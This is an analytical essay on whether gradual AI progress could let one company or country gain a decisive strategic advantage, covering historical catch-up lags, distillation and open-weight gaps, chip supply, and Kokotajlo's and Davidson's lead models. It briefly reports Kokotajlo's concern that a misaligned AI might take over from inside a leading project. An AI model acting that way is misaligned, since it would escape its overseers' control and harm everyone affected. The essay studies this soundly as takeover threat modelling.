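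Christiano explained AlphaZero by saying that hardly anyone had been investing in Go. He thought that by 2021 AI as a whole was already scaling up like an industry and producing fewer and fewer big surprises. Epoch's index fits this fairly well, since the step in 2024 was much smaller than the one in Go. But the two measures are so different that the comparison is only weak evidence.

### How much the record so far can settle

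Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how AI will progress once it is far more capable than it is today. Christiano expects progress to stay gradual, even in AI's ability to improve AI, because we can measure its performance on that task too.

Yudkowsky does not expect early progress to reveal the jump. He compared GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to a car that can drive itself in 99 percent of situations, which is worth almost nothing until it can handle the rest. He thinks AI will be similarly limited until it is complete enough to work without human civilisation. He said that asking him for earlier signs was like asking for predictions about global warming at the level of *Homo erectus*. Christiano complained that this left Yudkowsky with no short-term predictions that anybody could check.

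The smooth record favours Christiano's view only slightly, because Yudkowsky's view also allows for smooth progress before the threshold. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and thinks a smooth record had a 95 percent chance of occurring if Christiano is right and a 70 percent chance if Yudkowsky is. The record should then raise their probability for Christiano's view from 50 percent to about 58 percent. To move further, they would need evidence on which the two views differ more, such as how AI progresses when AI does nearly all the research.

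Christiano's own economic test also remains open, since nothing like a four-year doubling of world output has begun.

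## How does shared knowledge keep one group from staying ahead?

If AI keeps improving through many small advances, a group can pull far ahead only if its rivals are slow to learn what it has learned. In two June 2008 blog posts, *History of Transition Inequality* and *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that with each great change in the economy, rivals had caught up faster, so being first had brought smaller and smaller rewards.

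Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a steady rate. By his estimates, the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that each new mode had grown 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. He thought another mode might be due, in which the economy could double every week to every month. To judge who would benefit, he looked at how much the groups that started the earlier modes had gained relative to everyone else.

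### Smaller rewards for being first

Early humans replaced their rivals almost completely. Later waves of people leaving Africa seem to have displaced the earlier ones, and everyone alive today descends from populations that at times numbered only a few thousand.

The first farmers gained less. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed about 20 to 50 percent of the later population. The rest came from local people who learned to farm quickly enough to survive.

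Western Europe, where industry began, had about 18 percent of the world's population in 1500 and about 4 percent when Hanson was writing. He guessed that at most half of all living people descend from the western Europeans of 1500, and concluded that the group's share of the world's population, counting descendants, had grown less than 2.5 times. Half divided by 18 percent is closer to 2.8, but the estimate is rough. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on its neighbours.

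A reader objected that the inequality that matters is in power, and that the number of descendants is a poor measure of power. Hanson himself noted that western Europe had gained more in output than in population. By 1914 European states ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and a count of descendants would not show this.

The pattern holds better within western Europe. In 1870 British output per person was about one and a half times the regional average, and several neighbours caught up over the next century. So Britain's lead over countries that could readily learn from it was much smaller and shorter than western Europe's lead over the rest of the world.

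Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He expected the transition to last a few years at most, so he was not assuming a slow takeoff. But he was extrapolating from only a few cases, and the oldest are poorly understood.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same question in June 2011. The motion was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, thought people could probably learn little about him from this result, because contrarians usually win such debates.

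### Generations, sharing and interdependence

Hanson offered three explanations for the shrinking rewards. One is that the economy came to double in fewer human generations. For example, suppose the first group keeps its discovery to itself for a tenth of a doubling time and can raise 1 percent more surviving children per generation than its neighbours as a result. In the foraging era, a tenth of a doubling time was 25,000 years, or about 1,000 generations, and the group would have grown about 20,000-fold relative to its neighbours. In the farming era it was 100 years, or four generations, and the group would have gained 4 percent. In the industrial era it is 18 months, much less than one generation.

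Hanson admitted that this explanation is sensitive to changes in the length of a generation, so it gives little reassurance about AI. He expects the new economy to take a week or a month to double. A company can start another copy of a program in minutes, so AI systems could go through many generations in that time.

His second explanation, that people have become better at sharing information, bears more directly on AI. A useful brain mutation spreads only if its carriers have more surviving children than other people, so by the time most people have it, most people are the carriers' descendants. But anyone who watches a farmer plant seeds can learn to do the same, so the practice can spread across the world while its inventors' descendants remain a small minority.

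How far a group gets ahead can depend heavily on how long others take to copy its discovery. Suppose a group that makes up 1 percent of a population finds a method that lets it grow 10 percent a year faster than everyone else. If the others adopt the method after four years, the group will have about 1.5 percent of the total. If they take fifty years, it will have about 54 percent. If they can never adopt it, the group will eventually have nearly everything.

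This explanation applies only to groups that can use each other's insights. Chimpanzees could not have learned to talk by watching humans. If only a very capable AI could use another AI's discoveries, people without such an AI would be in the chimpanzees' position, but rival AI companies with similar systems could still use those discoveries.

Hanson's third explanation is that it is harder to displace people you depend on, so a small group finds it harder to displace the rest as larger parts of the world come to depend on each other. In his account, western Europe was effectively a single unit in the Industrial Revolution, so Britain gained little on its neighbours while the region gained more on outsiders.

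In November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the winner of a competition finishes ahead, and the list appears in his book with Yudkowsky. One factor is leaks, since competitors who learn about each other's work will copy the best of it. Another is shared standards, which make leaks easier to understand and use. For example, a phone maker can more readily adopt a rival's design if both use the same parts and software. Dependence on suppliers also narrows the winner's lead, because the suppliers get part of the gains. Hanson attributed the shrinking rewards for winners mainly to leaks.

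Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on the list but added others, some of which help the leader. Competitors with very different designs have less use for each other's secrets. They are also less likely to share information if they have different values or think the first to finish will win everything. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor can improve itself, as he did when explaining Engelbart's failure.

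### Spinning machines and atomic bombs

Britain tried to stop its inventions from spreading. A 1718 law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers to go abroad, and between 1750 and the 1780s Parliament banned the export of more and more kinds of textile machinery and tools.

These laws delayed the spread of the new machines by less than a generation. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. By 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a mill of the same kind near Düsseldorf, which he also named Cromford. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in a mill owned by one of Arkwright's partners, left for America with the designs memorized. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

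The merchants who hired Slater already had spinning machines modelled on Arkwright's, but they couldn't get them to work properly without somebody who had run such machines. So part of the delay of 13 to 19 years was probably due to a lack of practical knowledge that nobody could get from a drawing, and the delay ended when Slater brought that knowledge with him.

The United States guarded its atomic bomb much more closely. The Manhattan Project worked at remote sites, censored its employees' letters and told most of them only what they needed for their own jobs. It tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The American government had also published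 a general account of the project in August 1945, by which time everybody knew that such a bomb would work.

American officials overestimated how long their lead would last. In September 1949, the CIA still thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets had already tested one, but American officials had not yet confirmed the test.

Espionage is usually thought to have saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb, but it could not supply uranium or factories. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, four years after the American one, partly because the Soviet Union had very little uranium until it seized German stocks at the end of the war. The Soviets then took 32 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, about as long as the Americans had taken. The war had ruined much of the country, and even with a stolen design it needed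 years to build the plants that made the plutonium.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a table of strategically important technology races. For six of the technologies it includes, these are the dates and lags for the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb (test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
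| Two-stage fusion bomb (test) | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile (full-range flight) | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads (deployment) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

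Some of these short lags occurred without leaks. The Soviet Union and the United States were working on satellites at the same time, and each would have launched one without the other's secrets. So a leader can keep every secret and still have a rival close behind, if the rival is rich and working on the same problem.

Other countries took much longer. China tested a fission bomb 19 years after the United States, and in 2003 it became the third country to send a person into space on its own rocket, 42 years after the first. So these races are good evidence that a rival of similar size will soon develop the same technology as the leader, but weaker evidence that the technology will soon reach everyone.

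### How discoveries spread between AI developers

AI companies learn a great deal from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model the next year. Companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or hardware.

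Still, a successful product shows competitors what is possible. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid most of the model's reasoning from users, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later. DeepSeek also published the weights and described its methods, so other companies could build on them without solving the problem again.

Employees who change companies take what they know with them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Eighteenth-century Britain, by contrast, tried to keep its skilled workers from leaving the country.

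A company can also imitate a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which researchers call distillation. This works even if the two models have different designs, because the company only needs the text of the rival's answers. Distillation weakens Yudkowsky's point that competitors with different designs have less use for each other's secrets.

Governments and AI companies have tried to stop distillation. In July 2026, less than a week after China's Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on the market for open models. AI developers usually complain that distillation breaks their terms of service rather than their copyright, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects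 a model's weights.

Some information spreads through theft and leaks. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

Publishing a model's weights is the most complete way to share it. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, study it and train it further. This makes open-weight models a convenient way to measure how quickly AI capabilities spread.

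### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had put the lag at three months in an earlier edition of the comparison.

The average gap in scores since January 2026 was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The discrepancy may come partly from how people measure a lag. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Counting this as a five-month lag makes Kimi K2.6 look closer than it was, because it still hadn't matched Gemini 3 Pro's score.

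*How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match closed ones. For a range of scores on each test, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach the score and the first open one. It put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The paper's authors suspect that developers of open models train them to do well on the public tests, and that the gap is probably larger still in real work. However, testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may not work quite as well, which could exaggerate the lag on private tests.

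The method counts only scores that open models have reached. If no open model matches a closed model for three years, the closed model's lead won't affect the average until those three years are over. A short average lag therefore means that past leads were short, but the current one could last longer.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short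 tasks and further behind on the simulated attack.

These sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. AISI measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The disagreement could come from using different tests, and both sets of figures depend on only a few important open models.

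The followers can be small companies. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at its release, but behind the leading American models. A company evidently doesn't need resources on the leaders' scale to match what they had done some months before.

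The newest figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026 using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. A single measurement therefore depends a good deal on how recently somebody released a new model.

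A company trying to dominate the others would have most to fear from its nearest rival, which may be another closed developer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. Models typically held it for about seven weeks, and since GPT-4 none has held it much longer than three months. The count is apparently by model, so it may include companies beating their own records. Even so, no developer kept a large public lead for long.

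At the present pace, a lead of a few months gives a company only modestly better technology. If the efficiency of AI software improves 2.5-fold a year, a company four months ahead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals', or about 2.2 times if the improvement is tenfold a year. If rivals can copy its advances after four months, a company would have to double its strength relative to them about every 12 days to gain a thousandfold advantage in that time. A lead of the same length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster, which is one reason Kokotajlo thinks a project that hoards its discoveries could gain a decisive advantage.

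### Models that outsiders never see

A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* thought Hanson's historical comparison failed in one important respect, because AI is easier to keep secret than farming methods or industrial machines. Other people can observe those or take them apart, but it's very hard for outsiders to work out how code works if a company keeps it on its own server. The reader concluded that AI might create more inequality than farming or industry had.

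However, if outsiders do get into the server, they can copy much more at once. A merchant who stole the design of a spinning machine still had to build the machine and find someone to run it, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights has a finished product that will work on suitable hardware.

Unreleased models also affect measurements of how far rivals lag behind. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with models they hadn't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Competitors may also have unreleased models, so we can't just add the leader's delay to the public lag. If the leader waits seven months to release a model, the follower waits one, and the releases are four months apart, then the follower finished its model ten months after the leader.

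This problem grew in 2026, when developers withheld or restricted some of their strongest models. In June, as GLM-5.2 was drawing praise, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Withholding a model can conceal the true gap and also lengthen it, because competitors can't distil a model without access to it.

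Past lags may also be a poor guide to how quickly rivals will match the newest models. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in April 2026 in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* later reported that Chinese models were still behind on cyber tasks, though improving, and suggested that distillation, or training on another model's answers, might explain the gap. If American companies prevent their models from answering dangerous questions, a rival that trains on those models' answers will learn less about dangerous subjects than about others.

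Developers might also stop publishing weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model. But it never released those of the much larger Behemoth, and it kept its later Muse Spark closed. @IT reports that developers of open models are taking longer to publish the weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Without open models, rivals could still recruit each other's staff or distil each other's products, but small companies would find it much harder to catch up.

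How much secrecy helps depends on where a project's progress comes from. Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point after which an AI system produces most of its own improvement. In the discussion under her guide to his book, Grace pointed out that before crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Even perfect secrecy would therefore protect only a small part of the project's progress before crossover, though it would protect most of it afterward.

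### The need for chips

The Soviet Union had the design of the atomic bomb years before it had enough plutonium. Similarly, an AI company may know how to train a better model but lack the computers to do it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was these restrictions, not a lack of money.

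So far, Chinese companies have stayed close with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

General improvements in AI software would explain only part of this. At 2.5-fold and tenfold a year, they would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in that time. Distillation might explain some of the rest, since it lets a follower benefit from the leader's spending. But Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and the index may miss abilities that a larger training run provides.

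Companies need chips to run their models as well as to train them. Suppose shared knowledge gives two companies models that are equally good at research, but one company has ten times as many chips. That company can run about ten times as many copies and test many more ideas. This advantage would matter most if AI did nearly all the research. But it would go to a company that already owned a large share of the world's computing power, so it is a poor route to dominance for a group that starts small.

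A shortage of chips handicaps a follower less if its model needs less computing power to run. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, a long run at advertised prices cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices are only a rough guide to how much computing each model uses, because companies set different profit margins and may sell at a loss. DeepSeek's model also didn't get as far in the attack.

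Hanson's point about interdependence applies most clearly to the supply of chips. Several leading American AI companies buy their chips from Nvidia, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and competitors such as Google. TSMC depends on ASML's machines. These suppliers profit from every AI company's growth and would lose bargaining power if one company became their only customer, so they have good reason to keep selling to its rivals. Laws can override that interest, and Hanson's list includes legal barriers that keep competitors from sharing information or supplies. Export controls have created such barriers for Chinese companies, but the leading American companies can still buy from the same suppliers.

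## Could a lead become decisive without a jump?

Bostrom compares leads with takeoff lengths. A project six months ahead would finish a three-month takeoff before its rival began one, but in a ten-year takeoff its rival would be close behind throughout. The three-month takeoff need not include a jump, because a feedback loop could produce it through thousands of small improvements. Premise 2 is therefore too strong as it stands, since a group could also pull far ahead through continuous progress if it finished before anyone else could copy it.

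Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes how a lead might become decisive. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American laboratories will very likely get there first, and its AI will probably improve mainly through better software. The resulting rapid progress would increase the risk that one laboratory or government gains a decisive strategic advantage.

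A takeoff that lasts for years is harder for one project to win. Christiano thinks a lead of twelve months might be decisive even in a slow takeoff, because a year would contain as much progress as several decades do now. But he thinks getting that far ahead would be about as hard as building aircraft thirty years early, since the leader would have to make all that progress before anyone else did.

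### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo assumed Christiano's forecast of an Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and began his argument with war. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo imagined similar ratings for countries, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of around 1910. He was fairly confident that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that fighter planes facing planes thirty years older would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry.

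He added that he was no historian. His examples also concern battles, and sinking an old fleet is easier than occupying a continent.

If a thirty-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, and everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) and 3 years should be enough. No country got thirty years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo thought an AI project might gain an equivalent lead by hoarding its discoveries. In his model, each project finds ideas at its own rate and decides whether to publish them. It can use its own ideas and everything that others publish.

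Suppose the leader finds 12 ideas a year and its nearest rival finds 10. Both keep their own ideas secret but use the 200 a year that everyone else publishes. After five years the leader has 1,060 ideas and the rival has 1,050. The leader has more ideas than anyone else, though it found about 5 percent of the new ones, and its lead grows every year. The lead would grow faster if projects with more ideas found new ones more quickly.

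Kokotajlo thought a project could keep this up for several years. Spying and leaks depend on people and institutions, which he expected to work at roughly their usual speed even when research was much faster. Investors, a parent company or a government could also support the project while it sold nothing. He noted that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time.

Living on investors' money would be harder in a fast-growing economy. If the project receives the same sum every year while companies that sell their AI double their revenue annually, its budget relative to their revenue will fall to an eighth of its starting level after three years. The project could avoid this by selling access to its AI while keeping its methods secret, though customers might train their own models on the AI's answers. A government could also fund the project from tax revenue, which would grow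 with the economy.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" once AI research starts to speed up. Leaks, spying and sales cut the first company's lead from a year to six months, which he equated with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. However, if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his thirty-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

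His estimate of at least 30 percent included cases where the AI itself became able to take over. He worried less about ambitious people than about an AI that did not share its makers' goals and took over from inside the leading project.

### Counting a lead in ideas and in years

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), from around January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of this argument. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach where the leader is now.

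Suppose a project gains access to 10 new ideas a year. A three-year lead gives it 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and a thirty-year lead gives it 300. If everyone's pace then rises tenfold, to 100 ideas a year, a project that was three years ahead still has its 30 secret ideas, but its rivals need only 0.3 years to find as many. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, the project now needs a three-year lead to dominate, which at the new pace means 300 ideas.

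The faster pace hasn't brought the project any closer in terms of ideas, because it still needs 300 and has only 30. Kokotajlo concluded that if a project makes only a small part of the overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. Christiano had said something similar about aircraft.

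Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the gap in capability grows but the gap in time stays the same, because the follower speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader did. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, both projects speed up at the same time, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks.

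The outcome therefore depends heavily on the leader's share of the research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. Suppose again that the leader needs 300 secret ideas and has 30, but that the world now finds 1,000 a year. If the leader finds 10 percent of them and its nearest rival finds 9 percent, its lead grows by 10 ideas a year and takes 27 years to reach 300. If the leader finds 30 percent and the rival 10 percent, its lead grows by 200 a year and takes about sixteen months. But a company doing 30 percent of the world's most important research would start with more than the tiny share of the world's power assumed in the original argument.

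Kokotajlo kept two other steps of his argument, that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He also listed ways a lead might grow. A company known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But he thought these effects would have to be very strong to offset the shrinking of the lead. In the comments, he agreed that a decisive advantage was still possible in a slow takeoff, but said that his main argument now pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion.

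### How growth changes the value of a lead

How much more capable the leader is depends on both the length of its lead and how ability grows. If two projects grow exponentially at the same rate g, and one is L years ahead, it is always e^(gL) times as capable as the other. A three-year lead makes the leader about 9 percent more capable if ability grows 3 percent a year, and eight times as capable if ability doubles every year.

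This fits Kokotajlo's view that a shorter lead is enough when growth is faster. A thirty-year lead at 3 percent growth and a three-year lead at 30 percent both make the leader about 2.5 times as capable as its rival.

When growth speeds up, the effect on a project's lead depends on whether its rival speeds up at the same time. Suppose one project is three years ahead when shared discoveries raise both projects' growth rates from 3 percent to 30 percent. The leader remains 9 percent more capable, but its lead shrinks to 0.3 years. If instead each project speeds up only when it reaches a certain level on its own, the leader speeds up three years before its rival and is about 2.5 times as capable by the time the rival speeds up.

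A lead can become much more valuable if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises in proportion to ability. In a simple version, a project's ability is 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A follower on the same curve, three years behind, has an ability of 1/(T + 3 − t). The leader is then 1 + 3/(T − t) times as capable:

| Time left before T | Leader's growth rate at that moment | Leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's |
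|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% a year | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 33% a year | 2 |
| 1 year | 100% a year | 4 |
| 0.1 years | 1,000% a year | 31 |
| 0.01 years | 10,000% a year | 301 |

The leader is three years ahead in every row, and neither project's ability ever jumps. But a very small group would need more than a 31-fold advantage. If it began with 0.1 percent of the world's capability and became 31 times stronger relative to everyone else, it would have only about 3 percent. Under this formula, it would reach 50 percent about 26 hours before T, but by then its ability would be growing far too fast for the formula to describe any real project.

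The calculation also assumes that neither project learns from the other. If the follower can copy everything the leader knew four months ago, it is never more than four months behind. With 0.1 years left, the leader would then be only about 4 times as capable as the follower, instead of 31 times.

Physical limits also matter, since experiments and factories take time and nothing real can grow to infinity. Once the leader reaches a limit, the follower can catch up. Suppose ability can't rise beyond the level the leader reaches 0.1 years before its growth would become infinite. The leader's 31-fold advantage would shrink to 11-fold after two years and disappear after three, though the leader could do a great deal in that time.

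### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to whole countries in his 2025 essay for Forethought. He argues that growth could become faster than exponential once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much. But if larger economies did grow faster, the largest could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output.

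However, the largest economy might be a group of countries that trade with each other. If every country had the same AI, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc with about 75 percent of output and outgrow the United States. For example, if growth is hyperbolic and the American economy alone would reach infinity in 30 years, a bloc three times as large would reach it in 10. After nine years, the bloc's economy would be 21 times as large as the American one.

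Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A group with 0.1 percent would fall too far behind to catch up if everyone had the same AI.

A country with more than half of world output could threaten to stop trading. Even if this cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, it would still have more than half of the world's output, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. Other countries might therefore accept terms of trade that let it continue to outgrow them. It could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

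Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. To prevent it, the leading country's government would have to stop its own companies from selling products that foreigners could study or take apart, even though the sales would make the country richer. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks a US-led alliance might make such an effort against authoritarian countries by extending existing controls on AI chips.

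Kokotajlo argued in the comments on Forethought's essay that copying the leader's products would be too slow to matter. If the leader were progressing 100 times as fast as usual, human engineers abroad would still need months or years to work out how its products were made, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies a product starts with clues about how it works.

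The two then found they had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if other countries had equally good AI, but he expected them to be months behind. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, a project six months behind still doesn't have AI that matches the best human researchers when the leader's software is improving 100 times as fast as normal.

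Davidson accepted that in such a fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. A country like Germany might fail to keep up using Chinese AI that was six months behind. But if American companies were competing for customers, they might sell Germany their best AI. Once the leader's software stopped improving so quickly, followers would also get AI about as good as the leader's. They might still have time to catch up if building a robot economy took many more years.

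Kokotajlo thought that even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, if there was no war or trade embargo. But when he worked through an example where Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, he decided that the United States would catch up fairly quickly. A small group with better ideas might likewise lose its lead to a rival with many more chips.

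A single company would struggle most to get enough machines and factories. Davidson imagines a company that gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI chips. Before a rival catches up, it has to build more physical equipment than everyone else owns, and he values everyone else's at about $400 trillion. If the company starts with $1 trillion worth and has nine months, it must double its equipment every month. Davidson expected equipment to double about once a year soon after AGI arrives, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years.

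He later decided that this estimate understated the company's chances, because by the time its software stopped improving rapidly, its AI would be much better at designing robots than the first AGI was. He still thought the company would probably fail. In one of the scenarios he found most plausible, it has a six-month lead and $250 billion worth of equipment. To pass $400 trillion in that time, it would have to double its equipment about every 17 days.

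A country or company that did outgrow the world might not stay ahead for ever, since others could catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by taking control of resources in space, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth.

Economic size also doesn't guarantee domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but said that a country so far ahead would probably eventually find a way to prevent nuclear retaliation.

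### When does a head start last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulated competition between two economies, one of which started 3 to 24 months ahead in AI. The simulation tracked the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, hardware and capital. In some runs the leader's technological advantage faded as knowledge spread, while in others it helped the leader improve its AI still faster.

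The leader's advantage eventually faded in about 20 percent of the runs. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

These percentages do not measure how likely such outcomes are in reality. Sytsma chose the strength of the technological feedback at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, where any value above zero means that the technology gap tends to widen by itself. About five runs in eight therefore had a self-widening gap built in, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps in income.

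In this model, feedback determined whether a lead lasted, and the length of the head start had surprisingly little effect. When investment responded quickly, the gap closed in about a fifth of the runs whether the leader started 3 months ahead or 24. But lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with hundredfold gaps from 46 percent to 62 percent.

A lead can also grow without the AI doing research on itself, if wider use improves the AI and better AI gets used more widely. In Sytsma's model, this happens when the product of the strengths of those two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which leads in technology and use would otherwise fade. If both leads fade at 20 percent a year, the product of the fade rates is 0.04, so two effects of 0.21 each are enough. But this loop was the main cause of only 2 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Another 80 came from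 a loop in which the leader spent its extra income on hardware.

### Coalitions of followers

Christiano's supporters had told Kokotajlo that other projects would form coalitions against any project that got too far ahead. In Kokotajlo's model, a leader that hoards its ideas stays ahead partly because its rivals don't share theirs with each other. Suppose the leader does 30 percent of the research and five rivals do 14 percent each. If all six hoard their ideas, the leader has more than twice as many new ideas as any rival. If the five rivals share with each other but not with the leader, each of them has 70 new ideas for every 30 the leader has.

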